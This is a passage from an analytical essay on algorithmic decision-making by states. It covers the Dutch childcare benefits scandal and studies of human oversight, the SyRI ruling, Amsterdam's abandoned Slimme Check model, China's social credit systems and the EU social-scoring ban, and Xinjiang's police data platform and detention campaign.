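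The standard repayment period was 24 months, so the poor family would have to repay €480 a month. Parents could ask for a more lenient plan, but the department refused if it believed they had acted with malice or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, the department assumed this without checking whenever someone it had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000. Officials told a minister in 2019 that they had rejected around two-thirds of requests on these grounds. Some families lost their homes.

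*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, traces how the rule developed. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it thought the benefits department had to work like a machine and exceptions would disrupt its work. Weber had also compared bureaucracy to a machine, both to praise it and to warn about it.

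The law did not explicitly require all-or-nothing repayment. In 2009 the government's lawyer told the department that it could reduce a benefit proportionally, and called the stricter reading "arguable". The department chose the stricter reading, and the Council of State upheld it in court. Officials then told ministers that the court had left them no other legal option. This continued until the Council of State changed its position in October 2019.

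A second parliamentary inquiry, into Dutch anti-fraud policy more generally, reported in February 2024. Its chairman, van Nispen (2024), put more of the blame on politicians when he presented the report. He said they had made parents estimate their own income and bear the financial risk of getting it wrong, and had failed to clarify how to interpret the repayment article that officials and judges relied on.

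Political pressure made matters worse. In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim other benefits, and ministers promised a tougher approach. The benefits department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered as much every year. A new anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and the department stopped payments to all of their customers at once. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were guilty and 20 per cent innocent, but they had no figures to support this. In the CAF 11 case, the department kept pursuing parents after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation.

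The model cannot have caused most of this harm. If officials checked 100 applications a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, they checked about 8,400, and many more parents than that were victims. The all-or-nothing rule was also older than the model. Courts had upheld it by 2012, in a case about parents who had used the childcare agency De Appelbloesem. Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was a small but important part of the scandal.

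The scandal gives mixed support to Danaher. Parents were helpless largely because they could not find out what they had done wrong, as his first premise would predict. When they asked which document was missing, the department often did not answer. But officials could have answered without explaining any algorithm. The judges did not need an algorithm explained either, since they understood the all-or-nothing rule and upheld it for years.

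### Compensation

By the autumn of 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the authorities had recognised around 40,000 of them. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and many have also had debts cancelled. Parents with greater losses can claim more, but they must show what they lost, often with records from ten or fifteen years ago. This part of the scheme was still running in 2026. Amnesty International objects that the flat payment includes no compensation specifically for discrimination.

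### Would a human in the loop have helped?

The usual remedy for bad automated decisions is to require a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. Since 1995, European data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The Dutch model complied with this rule in form, because officials made the decisions on the applications it selected.

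The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people use such advice in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided on the employment of fictional teachers. They saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform and other information that cast doubt on it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

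| Participants | Did they follow an algorithm more than an expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, but they tested only whether people deferred to an algorithm more than to an expert, and people may defer to both too readily. The second experiment did find what they call selective adherence, in which people accept advice more readily when it confirms a stereotype about an ethnic group. A prejudiced official who did this would accept a model's wrong suspicions about minorities and question its other mistakes.

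The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the benefits scandal had dominated the news, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test a comparison group of civil servants before the scandal. If the explanation is right, the effect may fade as people forget.

Later experiments are less encouraging. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, many said they had put their company's interests before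 fairness. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race in up to 90 per cent of cases.

Neither experiment involved officials deciding on benefits, and study participants have less at stake than a civil servant handling a real family's file. But civil servants also have less time for each case, and Dutch officials knew less about how the model produced its results than participants in an experiment could know.

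The legal and technology scholar Ben Green criticises oversight rules more generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they mostly assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence contradicts. He also argues that the rules do harm by making it easier to adopt a faulty system and to blame the person overseeing it when it fails. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in tests. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Engin, Gordon and colleagues also argue that a person's formal presence is not enough for accountability, and that a human must always answer for some decisions, however good the software becomes.

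Green's proposal might have exposed the nationality indicator in 2013, but it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule. Even if an official had seen the scorecard, recognised that a parent had made an innocent mistake and wanted to help, the department, and for years a court, would have required full repayment. Human oversight depends on discretion as well as information, and parliament had decided against a hardship clause before the benefit existed.

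### The SyRI judgment

While the benefits scandal was unfolding, a Dutch court ruled on another fraud-detection system. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, allowed agencies to combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, to identify addresses where fraud was more likely. Agencies had used it in a few poor neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups and two well-known writers had sued the state over it.

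On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether it was accurate or discriminatory. It could not establish whether SyRI used machine learning. The government also did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them, so they had little chance to object. The government did not appeal.

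In this case judges used a privacy right to strike down a system because it was opaque, although Danaher treats privacy and opacity as separate problems. He had also expected courts to depend on experts to explain algorithms to them, but these judges did not need any because the state's refusal to explain the system was enough. The judgment left open whether a transparent system would be lawful, and Amsterdam was already trying to build one.

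### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's Slimme Check, or "Smart Check", was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published a detailed account of the project. The city left out nationality and chose a type of model that shows how much each of its 15 factors adds to a person's score. It also paid for outside reviews and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, most of whom opposed the project because they thought it treated applicants as suspects.

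The developers tested the model for bias by comparing how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality. Nationality was not an input to the model, but other factors can reveal it indirectly. The developers then changed the weight of each past case in the training data, and the difference shrank.

This was only one of several reasonable tests of fairness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A have made an error, compared with 100 of 1,000 in group B. A model finds half of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the applicants who made none:

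| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 56% | 36% |

Innocent people face the same risk in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in group B. When groups differ in how often they make errors, no imperfect model can make all of these rates equal, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. Danaher would want citizens to take part in that decision.

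In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. It was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also selected more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, had supported the project but cancelled it that November. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) includes Slimme Check in a comparison of six AI systems with features that can enable authoritarian practices. Amsterdam, however, did what critics of such systems usually ask for and stopped when the tests went badly.

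NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. A halt would leave officials to choose whom to investigate, as they did when they investigated every Ghanaian applicant for childcare benefit.

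## China's social credit system

Dutch officials scored applications for a single benefit, but many people outside China believe that the Chinese state gives every citizen one score that decides what they may do in every part of life. An analysis on the Dutch investment site Fondsnieuws rejects an account of such a system by Samantha Power, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, as "largely wrong, both in concept and in detail". In the speech it quotes, given at Harvard in February 2020, Power said that China was using AI to combine people's movements, purchases, social media posts and religion with the records of their family and friends. She said the score could affect their jobs, their freedom to travel and whether the police questioned them.

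If the score existed, critics would have good reason to call it totalitarian. Someone who criticised an official would risk losing access to jobs, loans and train tickets all at once. Nobody could be sure which acts counted, so cautious people would avoid anything that might, even in private, and the state would seldom need to arrest anyone. In *From Datafication to Data State*, the legal scholars Cheung and Chen make a more careful argument, describing a "data state" that can use data to monitor, evaluate and control people so thoroughly that they have little room to defend their autonomy. Such a state would not need to give each person a single score.

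### Four systems instead of one score

The Chinese government published its main plan for social credit in 2014, after years of food scandals, fraud and unpaid debts. According to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by a German research institute, the plan never included a score for all behaviour. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford summary of research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas (2024), distinguishes four kinds of system:

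- Courts and regulators keep blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the law.
- The central bank runs a register of loans and missed payments, much like credit bureaus elsewhere.
- Technology companies score their own customers.
- Some city governments award and deduct points for everyday conduct.

The central bank can let borrowers repair their records in its credit register. In December 2025 it announced a one-off measure to hide from lenders any missed payment of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) from the previous six years, if the borrower repaid it by the end of March 2026 (People's Bank of China, 2025).

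The best-known commercial score is Sesame Credit, from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. A Sesame Credit spokesperson told The Nation that the score used customers' purchases, bill payments, assets, education, occupation and transfers to other users. High scorers can get perks such as rentals without a deposit. The government left the technology companies out of the official system, but MERICS thinks Sesame Credit did much to spread the idea that a single national score exists.

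The official system also uses much less technology than its reputation suggests. MERICS found local officials sharing records in Excel worksheets and even as images. Only 10 to 25 per cent of the entries on various regulators' blacklists reached the central databases.

### From judgment to travel ban

The courts' list of defaulters is the most important blacklist. In the 28 cities that the government chose as models, it accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of all blacklistings. Suppose a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill and wins, but the customer still does not pay:

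1. The builder asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court orders the customer to pay and to declare any assets, and warns of the blacklist.
2. If the customer still does not pay, the court can ban "high spending", which includes flights and high-speed trains. It can do this even to someone who has no money.
3. The court adds the customer to the blacklist if it also finds dishonest conduct, as China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains. Examples are refusing to pay despite having the money, hiding assets and breaking the spending ban.
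4. The Supreme People's Court publishes the customer's name and part of their identity number, and sends the record to government departments, banks and transport companies. Ticket systems then reject that identity number.
5. Once the customer pays, the court must remove the entry within three working days. Otherwise most entries last two years, or up to five if the debtor used violence or was dishonest in several ways. Someone who can pay but refuses may stay on the list indefinitely.

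A listed person can ask the court to correct a mistake, and can take a refusal to a higher court.

The court relies on agreements with other agencies to enforce its list. In 2016 the court and 43 other central bodies promised to punish defaulters jointly, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* (2016). Cases with unpaid judgments had risen from 3.4 million in 2013 to 4.8 million in 2015. By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people and blocked about 27.3 million plane tickets, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019).

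The list has begun to shrink. Courts recorded 2.457 million additions and 2.821 million removals in 2024 (Zhitong Caijing, 2025), and *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports another fall in 2025. It also describes a debtor named Gu, who evaded the ban to take 25 trips abroad and moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards. A court eventually convicted him of refusing to comply with a judgment. Courts nationwide held 4,461 people criminally liable for this offence in 2025.

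Other countries also punish debtors in ways unrelated to the debt. The United States, for example, refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support. The penalties tied to China's list are much broader, and sometimes affect people who owe nothing. MERICS reports that some state schools refused places to the children of listed debtors, and that a company that had failed to pay a 600-yuan fine was put on the same list as firms that had defaulted on billions.

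### A city that counts points

The city schemes come closest to the score that Power described. Liu and Rona-Tas studied one that the government treats as a national model, in a north-eastern city of a million people they call "Meritown". Every adult starts with 1,000 points and a grade of A, on a scale from AAA to D. The traffic police, banks and other agencies supply data, and neighbourhood and village staff report matters such as how people dispose of their rubbish. AAA residents get discounts on heating, while the police monitor those with a D. The 2019 rulebook and later additions contain entries like these:

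| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Private tutoring by a state school teacher | −20 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |

About two-thirds of the punishable acts already violated a law or regulation. But 71 "severe" offences immediately lower a person's grade, and a quarter of them are political. Most of the political offences involve petitioning, which means taking a complaint to the authorities. Petitioning is legal, but local officials dislike it because it can get them into trouble with their superiors.

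The scheme also favours people who are already better off. Rural residents face 28 per cent of the penalties and get 6 per cent of the chances to earn rewards, while urban residents face 12 per cent of the penalties and get 48 per cent of the chances. These figures come from the rulebook, so actual scores may differ less. Government employees have more ways to reach AAA than anyone else, but they also face closer monitoring. They lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and cannot be promoted unless they earn bonus points every year. The scheme is therefore partly meant to discipline the state's own staff.

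Meritown is unusual. Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had such a scheme, and MERICS found that the ones it examined were voluntary and resembled airline loyalty programmes. In Xiamen, about 5 per cent of residents had activated their accounts. The central government has banned cities from punishing people for low scores.

### New rules without a law

Since 2025 the central government has tried to standardise the system. That March, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued 23 measures, which Interesse summarises in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. Every punishment must now have a legal or regulatory basis and fit the offence. The measures also call for more data sharing and new blacklists in property, internet services, recruitment and energy.

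Two national lists define what agencies may record and how they may punish people. The list of punishments allows 14 measures, including limits on jobs, spending, foreign travel and education (National Development and Reform Commission, 2025). Agencies may go beyond the list if a law or a Party or State Council policy document permits it, so the leadership can add a punishment without going through the legislature. New editions replaced both lists in April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

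Rules on "credit repair", in force since 1 April 2026, give people and companies a right to clear their records in most cases. The Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2026) reprints them in a notice to local offices. A minor breach, such as one that led to a warning, normally stays unpublished. Other breaches stay public for three months to a year, or one to three years if serious. After the minimum period, anyone who has corrected the breach can apply online for free and should usually get an answer within ten working days. The national credit website will not, in principle, publish individuals' bad records. The courts publish their list of defaulters on a separate site, under their own rules.

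China still has no national social credit law. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as unenacted in January 2026, and the NPCSC's *2026 Legislative Work Plan*, revised that April, does not include it even among the reserve projects. Cities continue to pass their own rules. The Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee's *Social Credit Regulations* (2026) cover both individuals and companies, and define social credit as how far they meet their legal duties and keep their agreements.

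Companies will get something closer to a national score. Under a State Council plan from March 2026, government departments will grade firms from A to D, and regulators are to inspect firms differently according to their grades (translated in Backer 2026, *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*).

### What Chinese citizens think of it

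In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and 1 per cent disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved most. More than 80 per cent of respondents used a commercial score, but only 7 per cent knew they were part of a government scheme. Even where a government scheme existed, only 11 per cent knew they were in it. Many respondents were probably thinking of the commercial score Sesame Credit and its perks when they answered.

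SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* describes Liu's 2020 poll of 1,173 city residents, in which 75 per cent supported recording misbehaviour on trains but only 49 per cent supported recording protests and petitions. Party members were less supportive than others, perhaps because they expected the system to monitor them more closely.

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether people support the system because they do not know about its repressive uses. They randomly assigned 750 students at three universities to four groups. One read about the system punishing a drunk driver, one read about it punishing a critic of the government, one read both accounts, and a control group read neither. Reading about the critic lowered support by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points from an average of 7.5 out of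 10. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise it. The students would have been unlikely to learn about punishments of critics from official news. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, the researchers found only one sentence about possible political repression in 646 state media reports.

People in a dictatorship may also hide their opinions from pollsters. Researchers can estimate how many do with a list experiment. They ask one group how many of three harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. They ask another group the same question about those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, though no individual has revealed their view of it. *Do Chinese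 Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, by Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues (2024), found that over 90 per cent of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments.

If people exaggerated their support for social credit as much, Kostka's 80 per cent would fall to between 40 and 60. That is only a rough guide, because criticising a credit scheme is less dangerous than criticising the Party. Xu, Kostka and Cao's result is more reliable than the 80 per cent figure, since fear should affect all the groups. If reading about the punished critic made some students more afraid to object, real support fell by more than 12 per cent. The students who learned of the repression still mostly supported the system.

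### The European Union's ban

The European Union banned social scoring in its AI Act of 2024, partly in response to reports about China. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment of either of these kinds:

- treatment in settings "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected"
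- treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity"

An AI system that cut people's housing benefit because of their social media posts would probably be illegal, though a bank may still use income and debts to score a loan application. The law's first draft covered only public authorities, but the final version also applies to companies.

The ban might miss much of what people fear about China. It covers only AI, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The ban might therefore not cover a program that adds up Meritown's fixed points, and it probably would not cover Australia's Robodebt formula. It might also not cover the court blacklist, which contains no score. The Dutch childcare model is more likely to count as AI because it learned its weights from past cases, but a court would still have to decide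 whether the treatment was disproportionate.

The EU's ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No fines for social scoring appear to be public. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a government that scored its citizens might face no fine.

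### Why a list can be enough

Joint sanctions need only a list, an identity number for each person and agencies that agree to act on the list. In *Rule of Trust*, Chen, Lin and Liu correct popular myths about social credit but still count joint sanctions among the system's four main mechanisms. Officials have also used blacklisting, or the threat of it, for political ends. In 2020 they threatened to blacklist parents in Inner Mongolia who took their children out of schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient.

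A ruler who wants to stop one kind of act may prefer a blacklist to a score. In a pure points system, people can make up for a forbidden act with enough volunteering, whereas a blacklisted person has to comply. The officials who designed Meritown's scheme apparently saw this problem, since severe offences there lower a person's grade regardless of how many points the person has.

The social credit system as it exists does not let the state steer everything people do. In the model cities, blacklists covered about 0.5 per cent of the population, mostly for unpaid court judgments, and many residents had never noticed the local scheme. According to MERICS, the state carries out most political surveillance through more secretive systems, including police databases and camera networks, which have advanced faster and under fewer legal limits.

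## The police data platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is the best documented of China's police databases. It covers Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. In late 2016 the authorities there began detaining people en masse in camps for "political education". Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people. The platform merged data about everyone in the region and sent officials the names of people to investigate. Critics of surveillance conclude from this that merged data and automatic flagging let a state repress a whole people, including those who have committed no crime.

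### From a mismatch to a camp

The Xinjiang police collected their data for this purpose, whereas the German occupiers of the Netherlands had to adapt an existing register. Checkpoints read identity cards, and some had "data doors" that secretly recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones. Petrol stations read number plates and made drivers swipe their identity cards. The platform also drew on facial recognition cameras, electricity use, parcel deliveries and the visitor records of schools and housing estates. Officials added details from home visits, including people's height, blood type and religious practice. The platform linked all these records through each person's national identity number.

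Officials used the platform through a phone app, which had a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention. They included the following:

| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Religion | Unofficial imams; people who went to Mecca without state permission; people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Movement | People who had returned from abroad, moved into or out of an area, or gone "off-grid" |
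| Home life | Households that used an "abnormal" amount of electricity or had too many children; people who seldom used the front door |
| Phones | People who had stopped using a smartphone; people whose phone was not in their own name |
| Relationships | People linked to someone abroad, on the run or under special watch |
| Past punishment | People who had been through political education; people who had served sentences for riots in 2009, and their families |

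A few of the types, such as people who know how to make explosives, have an obvious connection with violence. Most describe lawful behaviour.

Suppose a woman fills up her brother's car:

1. The petrol station records her identity card and the car's number plate. The car is in her brother's name, so the records do not match.
2. The platform sends an alert to an official's phone, with instructions to investigate.
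3. The official questions her and picks an explanation from a menu, such as a borrowed or rented car. In many investigations the official also searches the person's phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp, and records their relatives and bank account.
4. The official marks whether she seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.
5. If suspicion remains, the police and other officials may send her to a camp. Neither prosecutors nor courts appear to take part in the decision.

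### The app, the bulletins and the Aksu list

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. They reconstructed many of its screens and read the source code behind others. A person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. The screens and code are good evidence of what officials had to collect and which alerts they could receive. But Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so it could not see how the central computer selected people. It also could not tell from the app how often officials acted on an alert.

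Leaked documents fill part of this gap. ICIJ, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, published four secret bulletins about the platform in November 2019, together with a manual for running the camps. One of them, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports what happened to the 24,412 "suspicious persons" whom the platform flagged in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017:

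| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Not detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The police sent about 22 people to camps for every one they treated as a criminal suspect. The figures come from a single week in the four southern prefectures, early in the campaign, so they can't be used to estimate a yearly total. They also cover only people the platform had flagged, not people whom officials detained without its help.

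Another bulletin told officials in the region, which has about 25 million people, to screen almost 2 million users of the file-sharing app Zapya for links to terrorist groups. An expert on classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that the leaked files matched the official templates exactly. China's embassy in London called the files "pure fabrication and fake news".

A spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees in part of Aksu prefecture, which an anonymous source gave to Radio Free Asia, lists reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) explains how researchers checked it. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 relatives on it, and two of its identity numbers appeared on the Chinese courts' blacklist of debtors. One entry said the platform had flagged a woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When Human Rights Watch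 rang the number, the woman's sister answered.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of planning or supporting violence. About four in five of these people were merely related to someone who had shared forbidden material or been detained by the police. Officials detained another man on the list for failing to pay rent on his land, and others for being "generally untrustworthy". One man's offences were studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and later letting his wife wear a veil. No camera or phone is likely to have recorded his Quran study, so that information probably came from a person.

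The spreadsheet lists only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many others with foreign relatives or missed rent payments stayed free. The reasons officials recorded for the detentions also may not have been the real ones.

### Suspicion that spreads

The most common reasons on the Aksu list concerned people the detainees were related to or had called, travelled with or stayed with. Detention was also grounds for suspicion. A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Nur said that his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took him away.

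Rules like these can make a campaign grow without any new evidence. Suppose each detention causes the platform to flag two relatives, and officials detain 64 per cent of the people it flags, as they did in that week of June 2017. Then 100 detentions lead to 128 more, which lead to about 164 more, until there are no more relatives to flag or the camps are full. If each detention causes the platform to flag only one relative, the numbers shrink from 100 to 64 and then 41. Nobody has published the real rate for Xinjiang, but the example shows how a small change to a rule about relatives could affect thousands of people.

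The rules seem to have been crude. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform applied simple conditions, such as investigating a driver who did not own the car. Sania and colleagues likewise conclude that AI helped collect the data, for example through facial recognition, while simple rules determined who was detained. James Mulvenon, the documents expert who examined the leak for ICIJ, by contrast described the platform as a "cybernetic brain" that used machine learning in place of human judgement. His description is closer to Chinese officials' own advertising than to anything in the app. The June bulletin suggests something slightly more complex than single rules. It told officials to choose a punishment according to how dangerous each of a person's "tags" was, and to treat several tags as worse than one, which a clerk could do by hand.

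### A million officials

Even with the platform, the state still needed many people to watch the population, a need that had limited the Stasi. From 2014 Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials to visit people's homes regularly, and it trained many of them to use the app. By the end of 2017 it was sending more than a million to stay with families, according to an assessment by the UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022). The Chinese government says that 1.1 million officials have befriended 1.6 million residents. Xinjiang therefore had roughly one visiting official for every 24 residents, while the Stasi had one officer or informer for every 60 East Germans. The comparison is loose, because most of the visitors had other jobs and stayed for only a few days at a time. Still, a woman whose husband was in a camp told OHCHR that the visitors watched her family "all day long", even while she helped her children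 with their homework.

Automatic flagging created much of the platform's work for officials. Whenever a phone went silent or an electricity reading was unusual, the platform could send an official to the person's home, and the app scored officials on how well they completed these tasks. Refusing was dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the campaign also targeted officials considered disloyal.

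Many officials responded by pretending to investigate. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that when the platform lost track of a villager, colleagues would ask him, "You didn't go anywhere?", and if he agreed, they reported that he had been working in his fields. The official said that people marked as suspicious were at first taken into custody, but that later "we rarely marked someone as suspicious". Officials were tired, and some may have had a bad conscience. This is one person's account, but it suggests that officials still used some discretion within a system designed to control them as well as residents.

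### Flags and quotas

The same official gave another reason to doubt that software chose the detainees. At first the police arrested people they accused of spreading terrorist videos or joining riots. Then every area received a quota for arrests, "and so we began to arrest people randomly". They arrested drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. The authorities built more camps when the existing ones filled up.

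If this was common, the platform was often a pretext. Maya Wang, who led the research at Human Rights Watch, called such systems a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf". The government's suspicions also predated the software. OHCHR notes that local authorities began handing out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism in December 2014, more than a year before CETC, the military contractor behind the platform, announced that it had won the work. The signs included growing a big beard as a young man and suddenly giving up alcohol.

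Mass repression by quota is possible without computers. In 1937 Stalin's secret police gave each Soviet region quotas of people to shoot and to send to camps, and local officers filled them using card files and forced confessions. The Chinese leadership could probably have ordered something similar in Xinjiang without the platform.

The platform did more than provide a pretext. Officials had to respond to alerts about particular people, whereas a quota set only the number of people a police station had to detain. In the June bulletin, the regional command called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and told local leaders to supervise the cases personally. An official who wanted to leave a flagged neighbour alone had to record a reason that superiors could examine. At some checkpoints, officers could receive an instruction through the app to arrest a person immediately.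 Even so, the bulletin shows that a flagged person's status could help them. Public officials whom a check had cleared could write a guarantee for their employer, and students could receive "criticism and education".

The platform probably made the most difference to people outside the camps. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had moved around freely for a week after his release from a detention centre when an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police took him to a station and told him to avoid public places. When he asked whether he should stay at home, an officer replied, "Yes, that's better than this, right?" Under Mao Zedong, the state had kept almost everyone near their registered home, a restriction that would badly damage a modern economy. Xinjiang's checkpoints could let most workers through and stop the people on a list that changed every day, which police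 could not have done on nearly the same scale with card files.

### The Chinese government's account and the UN assessment

The Chinese government presents the campaign as a response to terrorism, and the violence it cites was real. Riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities from 2013 onward. The government says it has arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014 and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since 2016. It calls the camps vocational centres that were "schools by nature", and says all the trainees had graduated by December 2019.

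An absence of attacks would not show that the platform identified future attackers. Detaining hundreds of thousands of people and putting checkpoints on every main road might prevent attacks even if the police chose detainees badly. The low share of criminal suspects in the June bulletin and the reasons given on the Aksu list count against the government's claim that it targets terrorists precisely. The camp manual also requires staff to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the camps are schools.

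OHCHR spent several years on its assessment and published it on 31 August 2022. It interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. It judged a number of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, but never relied on them alone. It found that the official signs of extremism were often just ordinary religious practice or personal choice, and that police could automatically monitor and flag such behaviour. It also found allegations of torture credible, according to a UN summary reprinted in the USC US-China Institute's *UN Assessment of Human Rights in Xinjiang, August 31, 2022* (2022). OHCHR concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies", the trade-law publication WorldECR (2022) reported.

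### The platform since 2020 and newer AI

By 2020 the authorities were using the platform's data for more than detention. Human Rights Watch found that officials consulted it to vet applicants for police jobs, choose model Party members and select "politically reliable" Uyghurs for factory work in other parts of China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC also built a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority.

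There is much less evidence about the original platform after that. In August 2024 OHCHR said that many problematic laws and policies remained in place in Xinjiang, according to WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024). Sania and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the platform was still expanding, but only two of the sources they cite for the growth of the systems they studied are about China: the Human Rights Watch findings from 2020 and a 2024 report on software for detecting Uyghurs in Shanghai. Neither shows how the Xinjiang police use the platform today.

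More recent research concerns language models, which could do work that the platform left to people. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in *The Party's AI* (2025) that Chinese institutions were developing tools to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, with the stated aim of improving monitoring. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a ChatGPT account with suspected links to a Chinese government body. The user had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records. The proposal does not prove that anyone built the system. The chatbot helped only with the proposal, and comparing two databases does not require a language model.

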